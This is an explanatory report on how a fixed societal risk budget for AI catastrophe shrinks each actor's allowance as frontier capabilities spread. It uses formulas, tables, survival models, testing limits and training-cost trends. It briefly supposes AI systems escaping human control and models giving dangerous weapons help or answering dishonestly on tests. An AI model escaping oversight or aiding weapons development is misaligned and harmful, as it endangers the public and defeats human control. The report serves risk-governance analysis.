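# How the spread of frontier AI capabilities shrinks each actor's share of a fixed risk budget

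## What is a risk budget, and why does the number of actors matter?

A risk budget is the highest total probability of catastrophe, from all actors together over a stated period, that a society is willing to accept. This report considers catastrophes that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon with a model's help or an AI system escaping human control. An actor is any person, company or state whose decisions can cause such a catastrophe, and an actor's allowance is its share of the budget. If the budget stays fixed while more actors become able to cause a catastrophe, each allowance has to shrink. No single author has set out this argument in full. Its parts come from research on risk thresholds, studies of how quickly AI capabilities spread, models of how long civilisations survive, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work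 on technologies that would let many people cause mass destruction.

Suppose a society accepts a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and three companies are able to cause one. If they share this risk budget equally, each may run a risk of about 0.33% a year. If a hundred companies are able to cause a catastrophe, each company's share falls to about 0.01%. A company that kept its risk at 0.33% would then be running more than thirty times its share of the risk, even though its safety practices hadn't changed. If all hundred companies ran a 0.33% risk, and their failures were independent of one another, the chance of a catastrophe in any given year would be about 28%.

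The society in this example must require every company to be far safer than the original three were, keep most of the hundred from getting the capability, or accept a higher total risk. Better defences against the harm would make the first option easier, because they lower the risk each company poses even if the company changes nothing.

The phrase "risk budget" also has a narrower technical use. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for tracking AI risk continuously, divides a budget among the datasets, hardware and models that make up one AI system. The shares add up to a total in both uses, but in *CENTRY* a single organisation owns all the parts and can decide how to split the budget, whereas no one can do that for a hundred companies in different countries.

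### Totals and individual limits

A risk budget is a risk tolerance for one level of severity, catastrophe, counted across all actors. Risk tolerance is the usual term in risk management, and Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define it in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* as the aggregate risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. They prefer to state it as probability times severity per unit of time, such as a given chance per year of a given amount of economic damage. Where severity cannot be quantified, they accept a described scenario with a probability, such as a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

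A per-actor limit caps one actor's risk, whether or not anyone derived the cap from a total. It is easy to confuse with a risk budget, and Campos and colleagues come close to doing so. They define tolerance as the total risk society accepts, but then ask each developer to set a tolerance and commit to staying within it. (They regard this as a stopgap and argue that, in principle, regulators should set the figure through a democratic process.) The distinction makes no difference with one developer, but if ten developers each take society's whole tolerance as their own limit, the total risk could approach ten times what society accepts even though each developer stays within its limit.

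Regulators of older industries mostly limit risk per unit, such as per flight hour or per plant. The US aviation regulator's ceiling for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing is one per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one in 114,155 years of flying by a single plane. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the British nuclear industry considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Neither limit depends on the number of aircraft or plants. If airlines double their flying and the accident rate holds steady, the expected number of crashes doubles too. Regulators can accept this because the loss from a crash is bounded and investigators learn from each one. A per-unit rule is much less clearly suited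 to a catastrophe from which a society might not recover, because people care about the chance that it happens even once.

At least one leading developer now also argues that total risk matters. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risk from its models (Anthropic, 2026). In earlier versions, the company had committed to bring its own models' risk down to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. In the new version, it writes that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on multiple developers, "not just one", and that from society's point of view the risk to the whole ecosystem is what matters. Anthropic gives this as a reason for changing its commitments but does not quantify the total risk.

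### Why developers measure capability instead

In practice, developers usually work with capability thresholds rather than probabilities of harm. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as giving substantial help to a person building a biological weapon, that requires the developer to add safeguards or stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, lists such thresholds in nine companies' policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces the approach to Anthropic's first policy, which paired capability levels with the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

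Koessler and colleagues gave practical reasons for this in 2024. Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, is easy to measure and even to forecast, but it is a very imperfect guide to danger. Risk estimates address danger directly, but they are highly unreliable, and a company that must stay under a risk figure has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Capability is easier to test than risk and tracks danger better than compute does. Koessler and colleagues therefore advised companies to decide first how much risk is acceptable, then map the paths from a model's abilities to actual harm, and use that map to find the capability at which risk would become too high. Day-to-day decisions would rest mainly on this capability threshold, and the risk figure would justify where it was set.

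Campos and colleagues give an example of how the link might work. A panel of experts estimates which hacking tasks a model would have to complete before it raised the odds of a criminal group getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. Those tasks then form a test whose results can be interpreted in terms of risk. Fixing any two of the risk tolerance, the capability threshold and the required strength of the safeguards determines the third. Campos and colleagues observe that capability is usually what developers can vary, because they have few safeguards against the most serious harms.

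As the number of actors grows, each developer's allowance falls. If safeguards stay the same, the capability at which each developer has to stop must fall too. But a capability threshold written as a fixed description stays the same whether three companies can cross it or a hundred.

### How companies and regulators set tolerances now

Most companies have adopted the thresholds without the risk figure they should be based on. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, at 22%, while OpenAI scored 16% and xAI 13%. None of the companies expressed its tolerance as a product of severity and probability. OpenAI, for instance,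 counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not state what probability of such harm it would accept. No company documented how it arrived at its tolerance, and almost none mentioned seeking outside guidance on it.

The scores have limitations. Most of the assessors work at SaferAI, which also produced the Campos framework they took their criteria from. They graded documents, so a company with good private practice but sparse documentation would score badly. They also assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which predates version 3.0. But the finding about probability depends little on judgement, because it only requires checking whether a framework contains such a figure.

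The numerical thresholds that do appear tend to measure test performance rather than the yearly chance of catastrophe. In a comparison of company frameworks from November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies on safety, recorded two at xAI: its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and should be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Converting these pass marks into a yearly chance of catastrophe would require a further model of how wrong answers lead to harm. The institute found no public safety framework for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. By the summer of 2026 the larger Western companies had published fuller frameworks, but the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still reports that they "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds", and it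 advises Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

European rules let companies decide how much risk to accept. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that providers of the most advanced models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. A provider that signs must define measurable risk tiers based on what its model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached, and must add a safety margin. It must also estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but a word such as "moderate" or "critical" is enough. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers choose their own standard for acceptable risk but must do so in advance, which stops them from relaxing it when a release is near. The "overall systemic risk" that a provider must judge acceptable is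 the risk from its own model. Providers should look at other models on the market when they gather information, but the rules don't require a provider to lower its limit when another arrives.

No government or regulator appears to have set a total for AI catastrophe. The closest any came was in May 2024, when 27 nations and the EU announced at a summit in Seoul that they intended to define thresholds for frontier AI, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recounts. Their statement referred to the level of risk from "frontier AI models or systems", which could mean a society-wide total or a limit on each model. More than two years later, the groundwork for either is still missing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments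 companies made in Seoul all recommend risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined. Regulators who cannot yet say how to measure the risk from one model are not close to dividing a total among many.

### How large the risk might be already

A budget of 1% a year may seem strict or lax, depending on how high one thinks the present risk is. The broadest recent evidence comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, conducted in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates anonymously, see one another's reasons and may revise over several rounds. The experts judged that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than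 a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something less tangible, such as democracy.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by late 2030, current practice | With pragmatic, cost-effective mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

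A 10% chance over five years is roughly 2% a year if the risk is constant, so on these figures a single category would be twice the illustrative budget. Even with mitigations, the chance was still at least 5% for each of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues say that many frameworks for governing risk would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable.

Adding up the categories would not give the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the same event could count under several of them. The experts did not estimate that overall chance. Their figures are averages of personal judgement, with no record of past catastrophes to check them against. The estimates also depend heavily on how a catastrophe is defined. A loss of $100 billion is very large, but far short of the end of civilisation. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a much higher bar,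 800 million deaths in one case, produced estimates of between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. If a society set a risk budget without stating the severity, the same evidence could therefore put it far over the budget or comfortably under it.

### Who counts as an actor

The number of actors depends on how the catastrophe would happen. For an accident, or for loss of control over a system, the most important decisions are usually made by developers, the fairly small group of actors that train AI models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter wrote that they had assumed its obligations would apply to only about five to 15 providers. But they also cited estimates that within a few years hundreds of models would exceed the training-compute threshold above which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

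Deliberate misuse brings in many more people, because someone who wants to build a weapon needs only access to a capable model. It matters a lot whether that person is a user or a holder of the model. A user reaches the model through the developer's service, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close the account. A holder can run a model of a given capability level, meaning a fixed standard of what the model can do, and no other party can prevent it. Developers are holders of their own models, and others can become holders through open weights or distillation. Open weights are model parameters published for anyone to download, run and modify, and everyone who downloads them and is able to run them becomes a holder. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities, which can give a second developer a capability it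 did not develop independently.

These categories overlap somewhat. A holder who removes a model's safeguards and lets it act unsupervised could cause an accident as well as a crime. Saeri and colleagues kept a separate category, dangerous capabilities, for harms that could arise through misuse, misalignment or accident.

If a terrorist uses a company's chatbot to plan an attack, the risk should count against either the company's allowance or the terrorist's, but not both. It makes more sense to count it against the company's, because a terrorist will not observe an allowance and the company can still do something about the risk. The Delphi participants similarly assigned the highest responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and no more than moderate responsibility to users. This arrangement works less well once a model's weights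 are public. The developer can be held responsible for the decision to publish, but it cannot withdraw the copies, and each new holder decides alone what to do with the model.

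## How small does each share become as actors multiply?

If every actor gets the same allowance, its size depends on the risk budget, B, and the number of actors, N. Suppose each actor has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that one actor gets through the year without causing a catastrophe is 1 − p. If the actors' failures are independent, the chance that all N of them get through is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is the remainder:

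total risk = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Setting this total equal to B and solving for p gives the allowance:

p = 1 − (1 − B)^(1/N)

When the budget B is small, each actor's allowance is very close to B/N. Two actors would hardly ever cause a catastrophe in the same year, so the total risk is almost the sum of the individual risks. With a budget of 1%, the exact allowance is at most about half a percent larger than B/N.

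The table shows how the allowance falls if the budget is 1% a year. The last column gives the total risk if every actor takes the risk that was acceptable when there were only three.

| Actors | Allowance per actor per year | As odds | Total yearly risk at the three-actor allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33% | 1 in 299 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 1 in 995 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 0.010% | 1 in 9,950 | 28% |
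| 10,000 | 0.00010% | 1 in 995,000 | almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000010% | 1 in 99.5 million | almost 100% |

The total risk at first rises almost in proportion to the number of actors, then levels off because it cannot exceed 100%. It passes 50% at 207 actors and 90% at 688. With 10,000 actors, the average wait for the first catastrophe would be about eleven days.

The formula assumes that failures are independent, but a share of B/N per company keeps the total risk within B even if they aren't, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If many companies ran copies of one model with the same hidden flaw, their failures would tend to happen together, and the total risk would be lower than the formula gives. If either all the companies fail or none do, a hundred companies are no more likely to produce a catastrophic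 year than one. A regulator could use this to give each company a larger allowance, but only if it knew how closely the failures were linked.

An actor may also have to divide its own allowance. Campos and colleagues describe a developer "spending" its risk tolerance on different capabilities, allotting more to cyberattack risk if it wants to focus on coding. A developer that splits an allowance of one in 10,000 evenly among four kinds of harm has one in 40,000 for each.

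The same arithmetic applies to a developer's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a safety case about cyber misuse, in which seven components must all hold. Being 95% confident in the conclusion requires 99.3% confidence in each component. The formula above gives the same answer, because a 5% budget for doubt divided by seven leaves about 0.7% for each component.

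### How long a civilisation would last

A society that used its full risk budget of 1% every year would have a 37% chance of surviving a century and an even chance of lasting about 69 years. A society that hopes to last much longer needs a smaller budget, which also shrinks each actor's share.

John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, published a model in 2019 that connects a civilisation's lifetime to the number of actors able to end it. There are E such entities (the N of the allowance formula), each with the same probability P of ending civilisation in any year, and they act independently. The chance that civilisation still exists after y years is

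(1 − P)^(Ey)

Setting this to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time, which is about 0.7/(EP) when P is small. The median depends only on the product of E and P, so if the number of actors rises tenfold, each must become ten times safer to keep the median the same.

For a median survival of 1,000 years, EP can be at most 7 × 10^-4. If only two entities can end civilisation, each can pose a yearly risk of up to 0.00035, or about one in 2,900. With a million entities, keeping the risk to 1% over ten years requires P to be below 10^-9, or one in a billion a year. This is ten times stricter than the limit in the last row of the table, because the 1% covers ten years instead of one.

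Sotos was generalising an earlier model that the mathematician Joshua Cooper had developed to explain the Fermi paradox, the conflict between the assumption that Earth is nothing special and the lack of evidence for other civilisations. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, Cooper (2013) proposed that any species able to build spacecraft will soon use its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone. Neither model was about AI, but the arithmetic is the same for any technology that gives many separate actors the means to cause a catastrophe.

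### Where the number of actors comes from

To estimate E, Sotos counted scientists in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. About 180,000 people had written five or more articles between 2008 and 2015 with "genetic techniques" as a major keyword. He treated this as a rough measure of how many people understand genetic engineering well enough to make, or at least copy, a civilisation-ending pathogen. In a follow-up, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), he calculated that if each of them had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year, the median lifetime of civilisation would be 3.8 years.

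That result is hard to believe. Eleven years have passed since the end of the period he counted, and at a combined risk of about 16.5% a year, the chance of civilisation surviving them would have been about 14%. Its survival is weaker evidence against the result than it looks, since nobody would be around to do this calculation if civilisation had collapsed. Publishing five papers is also a lenient test of whether someone could make such a weapon, let alone release it effectively. Sotos calls this part of his argument speculative, although he also thinks one in a million is probably too low for people who really know how to collapse civilisation.

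He offers another count for readers who think the weapon would take a great deal of money as well as knowledge. If it cost $50 billion, about two dozen people and families could have afforded it when he wrote. At $10 billion the number was 228, and at $1 billion it was 2,755. With 2,755 actors at one in a million each, the median lifetime is 251 years. Lowering the assumed cost from $50 billion to $1 billion therefore raises E by a factor of more than a hundred and shrinks the allowance by the same factor.

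E stays constant in all these examples. If it grows, the exponent Ey in the survival formula is replaced by the total number of actor-years so far: 3,000 for a first year with 3,000 actors, plus 3,300 for a second year with 3,300, and so on. Take 3,000 actors with a one-in-a-million yearly risk each. If their number stays constant, the median lifetime is 231 years. If it grows by 10% a year, the median falls to about 33 years, and if it doubles every year, to about eight. To keep to a fixed yearly budget, each actor would have to halve its risk each time the number of actors doubled.

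Sotos uses the model to argue that adding one more dangerous actor hardly matters once there are many. The 3,001st actor shortens the median lifetime by 28 days, but the 30,001st shortens it by less than seven hours. He concludes that a superintelligence, meaning an intellect far beyond human ability in almost every field, might matter no more than one extra molecular biologist if its probability of ending civilisation were the same. The calculation is correct, but it is a poor guide to allocating a risk budget. The 30,001st actor has a smaller effect because the other 30,000 have already reduced the median lifetime to 23 years. Each new actor still adds one in a million to the yearly risk, until the total gets close to 100%. If actors were admitted one at a time because each made little difference to the median lifetime, the total risk would keep rising.

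The model also assumes that every trigger, such as the release of a pathogen, ends civilisation, with no separate term for vaccines, quarantine or luck. Defences matter only by lowering E, because an actor whose attack would fail does not count as able to end civilisation. This keeps the formula simple but makes it awkward to represent a partial defence, such as one that stops nine in ten attacks whoever launches them. The natural way is to leave E unchanged and divide P by ten.

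### When actors differ, and when nobody knows the risk

Real actors vary in motive and skill, so they won't all have the same P. Sotos stated in 2019 that a spread in P always lowers a civilisation's chance of survival. This is true if the spread is between actors and the average stays the same. With two actors whose risks are m + d and m − d, the chance that neither causes a catastrophe is

(1 − m − d)(1 − m + d) = (1 − m)² − d²

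If both had the average risk m, the chance would be (1 − m)², so the difference between their risks lowers the chance by d². The same reasoning applies pair by pair to any number of actors.

The difference is tiny when the risks are small. If two actors each carry a 1% yearly risk, the chance of a year without catastrophe is 98.01%, compared with 98% if one carries a 2% risk and the other none. Sotos in effect concedes this in his follow-up, where he shows that an actor with k times the usual risk can count as k ordinary actors, as long as no one's yearly probability exceeds about 0.1. The sum of the risks therefore matters much more for the budget than how they are distributed.

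One reckless actor can still use up the whole budget, because the budget covers the actors' combined risk. If every actor has an equal share, one that takes a thousand times its share uses as much of the budget as a thousand actors who stay within theirs. In Sotos's example of 2,755 wealthy actors, civilisation's median lifetime falls from 251 years to 4.2 if just one of them has a 15% yearly chance of ending it. The others' risk doesn't change, so the average risk per actor rises more than fiftyfold.

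Uncertainty about a P that all the actors share has the opposite effect. Nobody knows, for instance, how much a given model would help an untrained person to make a weapon, and the answer may be much the same for everyone who has the model. Suppose 10,000 actors all have the same yearly risk, which is either one in a million or one in 10,000, with even odds. The average is about one in 20,000. If that were the true value, the chance of getting through ten years without a disaster would be 0.6%. But the chance is about 90% in the low-risk case and almost zero in the high-risk case, so the overall chance is about 45%. Using the average P greatly understates the chance of avoiding disaster because the high-risk case, however bad, can't reduce the 90% chance in the low-risk case.

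Over long periods the difference becomes enormous. In Sotos's model, after 80 times the median lifetime only about one civilisation in 10^24 survives. Compare this with a formula from Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, which was written for computers that must almost never fail. An observer who knows nothing in advance about a system's failure rate watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is then

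t₀/(t₀ + t)

The median here is t₀, and the chance of lasting 80 times as long is one in 81. The gap exists because a system that has lasted a long time probably had a low failure rate all along.

This does not justify a larger allowance. If the yearly total is small for every plausible value of P, the effect almost disappears and the budget depends on the average P. With a hundred actors and the same two possible values, the risk over one year is about 0.5% by either method, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that P is one in 10,000. A society that set its allowances by assuming the lower value would have an even chance of underestimating P by a factor of a hundred.

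### Why nobody can verify a very small allowance

A clean record proves little. With t set to one year, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 1/(t₀ + 1) chance of a catastrophe in the next year after t₀ years without one. An actor with ten clean years would get an estimate of one in eleven. It would need 999,999 clean years to bring the estimate down to one in a million, which is roughly the allowance with 10,000 actors.

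That applies to an observer who starts with no opinion about the actor. An observer with good reasons to trust the actor can reach a low estimate sooner, but the estimate then rests mostly on those reasons. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who wants to conclude that the median time to failure is a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must start out believing it is close to a million.

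Testing many copies at once helps, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli worked out for NASA how long it would take to see one failure in a system that fails on average once in 10^10 hours. That rate is about one failure in 1.1 million years, which is close to an allowance of one in a million a year.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
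|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

The last row could describe a world in which 10,000 actors all keep to their allowance. Even then, collecting enough experience for a rough estimate would take about a century, and the event to be observed would be the catastrophe itself. The estimate would also be an average over all the actors, so it would not show which of them had kept to their allowance.

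A developer's record with earlier models is also weak evidence about the next one. If a method has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put its expected chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, a developer that had safely released ten models would have about a one-in-twelve chance of failing with the eleventh. They consider even this optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

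#### Faster tests

An AI model is easier to test than an aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run many copies of it and put years' worth of requests through them in days. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject after about 20 years and agreed that cheap computing had made very extensive testing feasible. But they pointed out that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test set-up is realistic and whether it can reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one.

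Suppose a public AI service answers a billion requests a day, and a single bad answer could cause a catastrophe. If the service is allowed a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe a year, each answer can have only about a three in 10^18 chance of causing one. To support that figure by testing alone, the developer would need to test about as many requests as the service normally handles in a million years, without one bad answer.

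Direct testing cannot reach such numbers, so researchers have tried to extrapolate from smaller tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while deployed models handle billions a day. They estimated the probability that a model would give a bad answer to each request, rather than recording only whether it did, because even a request the model almost always refuses may occasionally succeed. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way as they added requests, so they fitted a line to the ten highest and extended it. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

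That is a real advance, and developers could use it to find problems before release. But the forecasts extended over at most three orders of magnitude, and going from a thousand requests to a billion takes six. They also depend on the rare requests behaving like the common ones. If the rare requests are of a different kind, no method that tests only the common ones can predict how the model will respond to them. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tried the same kind of forecast on toxic requests from real users, scoring each by the probability that the model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. OpenAI simulates a model's deployment to estimate how often it misbehaves, but according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), this approach loses resolution once events become rare enough.

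A more recent method addresses failures nobody has thought of. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapted a technique that ecologists can use to estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a new species. A developer tests its system on one task after another, updating an upper limit on the chance that the next task will produce a new kind of failure. It can stop when the limit falls below a level it chose in advance, and it can check as often as it likes without invalidating the result.

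The guarantee holds only if the test tasks come from the same mix as real use, or differ from it in a known way. A terrorist looking for a weakness does not choose requests from a known mix. The developer must also set the chance that the guarantee is wrong, and the common setting of 5% is 50,000 times an allowance of one in a million.

#### When the argument might be wrong

A developer that cannot test its way to a small number might try to argue its way there, for example by showing that its model lacks some necessary skill. The difficulty is that the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, split the chance of a catastrophe, X, according to whether the argument about it, A, is sound:

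P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, then the overall chance is just over one in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the report is flawed, so lowering the original estimate would barely change the total.

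Ord and colleagues regard a one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is flawed as optimistic. They cite an analysis estimating that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A second, independent argument can reduce this problem, because both would have to fail. That is a good reason to ask developers for several separate lines of evidence, though the arguments may share assumptions that nobody has noticed.

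Safety cases for AI are far from the certainty this would require. Barrett and colleagues aimed for 95% confidence, which leaves a 5% chance that the argument fails. To keep the risk within one in a million a year, the chance of catastrophe when it fails would have to be below one in 50,000. They expected even 99.3% confidence in each component to be very hard to reach, and they examined only a small fragment of a full safety case. They left open whether practical methods could ever give enough confidence to rule out catastrophic harms to the required level, though they thought several different arguments for the same claim might help.

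There may not be enough evidence to set a numerical limit for biological weapons, the catastrophe in Sotos's model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tried to derive common limits from the thresholds that AI companies had proposed, and found the evidence on biology too weak to support one.

Very low risks can still be achievable. Littlewood and Strigini cite American telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year despite their complex software. But people learned this by running many of them, and a switch that failed could be repaired. In their 2011 article, they argued that if no one can demonstrate that a system meets a requirement, society may have to accept limited confidence, refuse to use the system, or openly set a less demanding requirement, at least at first. Setting a less demanding requirement is difficult under a fixed risk budget, because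 looser limits for many actors can quickly add up to more than the total budget.

Testing can still expose a large breach. If a model gives dangerous help once in every thousand attempts, a few thousand tests will probably reveal it. But no available test can distinguish an actor whose yearly risk is one in a million from one whose risk is one in 10,000. With 10,000 actors, the total risk would be 1% a year at the lower rate and 63% at the higher.

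## How do frontier capabilities reach more actors, and how quickly?

The number of actors that can reach a given capability level usually grows over time, which researchers call diffusion. Cheaper hardware and more efficient algorithms lower the cost of training a model to that level, so more companies can afford to develop one. Distillation also adds developers, because a company that trains on a rival's outputs needs less computing power. Open weights add holders who never trained a model themselves, while a developer that only sells access through an app adds users.

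### Cheaper training brings in new developers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled hardware and algorithms together. A company that invests i dollars in computing gets f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on hardware prices. Those operations produce a model whose performance is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_a depends on how efficient the algorithms are. Both functions improve over time, which has two results. A fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A fixed investment also buys better performance each year, so the largest investors can stay ahead, and this is the performance effect.

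In one illustration, a large company, a mid-sized company and an individual each have a constant budget, and any model that is good enough has "Capability X". At first, none of them can reach it. After one round of improvements the large company can, after a second the mid-sized company can, and after a third the individual can. By then, the large company's models are far beyond Capability X. Real training costs have fallen steeply in at least one field. Training a program to classify photographs in the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

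The access effect matters more for a risk budget because the danger usually comes from a fixed capability, such as the ability to guide someone through making a weapon. A large company's lead doesn't stop an individual from using that capability. The performance effect means that the largest investors will normally be the first to encounter each new danger, and for a while the only ones. So at each new capability level, the number of actors starts at a few companies and then grows.

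Pilz and colleagues assumed constant budgets for simplicity, but leading developers have spent more and more. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. Larger budgets bring new capabilities sooner without making the old ones more expensive for others to reproduce. Secrecy slows diffusion, because leading developers now publish little about their algorithms, and smaller companies may have to wait for leaks, for staff to change jobs, or for someone else to make the same discovery.

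### How fast the cost falls

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful recent estimate of how quickly the computing needed to reach a given capability falls. Its central estimate is about sixfold a year. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. They measured how much capability rose with computing alone within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes. They attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms.

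Hardware adds a smaller gain than algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 each year, and cites an older estimate of a factor of three for algorithms. The table applies these rates to a training run that costs $100 million today.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Cost after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
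|---|---|---|---|
| 3× (older estimate, algorithms only) | $33 million | $11 million | $3.7 million |
| 6× (central estimate, algorithms only) | $17 million | $2.8 million | $0.5 million |
| 7.8× (central estimate plus hardware) | $13 million | $1.6 million | $0.2 million |

The sixfold rate is very uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama families ranged from no gain to a fiftyfold gain a year, mainly because computing alone seemed to help some families much more than others. At fiftyfold a year, the $100 million run would cost $800 after three years, which seems implausible. With no gain from algorithms, only hardware would make the run cheaper, and it would still cost about $46 million.

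#### Smaller developers may gain less

The table also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing at every scale. Ho and colleagues assumed this because they lacked the data to test it, and there is good evidence against it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much extra computing it needed. Their measurements, combined with published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, explained a gain of less than a hundredfold at small scales.

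Most of the missing gain seems to come from algorithms that help more as training runs grow. The largest was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, the basis of today's language models. The transformer was about eight times as efficient at reaching a modest performance target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern. Three improvements that help at any scale reduced the computing needed for a small model by a combined factor of 3.5. Improvements that depend on scale can save a factor of 10 to 50 or more, but only for developers with enough computing to use them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no benefit until a developer has enough computing to use them.

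This weakens the access effect. As the cost of reproducing a capability falls from $100 million towards $1 million, the training run gets smaller, and some of the savings that lowered the cost may disappear. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their figures for large runs from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, while some open models released since 2025 have about a trillion. It is therefore hard to say how much of the savings a developer spending a few million dollars would lose.

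A newcomer also has to pay for more than the final training run. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, even those that mostly follow the leaders, such as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). The sums in the table are therefore closer to a minimum than to the full cost of becoming a developer.

### Do cheap models catch up with the best ones?

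Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the leaders' advantage will eventually shrink to almost nothing. They compared a developer whose investment grows 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000 on a model, with hardware and algorithms improving for both. The big spender's lead grows at first, then shrinks.

The argument depends on diminishing returns. A language model's error in predicting text falls as a power of the computing used to train it, so each further reduction takes more computing than the last. On one common estimate, halving the error takes about 90 times as much computing, so a tenfold advantage in computing cuts the error by only about 30%. If the weaker model gets 10% of answers wrong, the stronger one gets 7% wrong. Once progress has cut the weaker model's error rate to 1%, the stronger one's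 is 0.7%, and few users would notice the difference.

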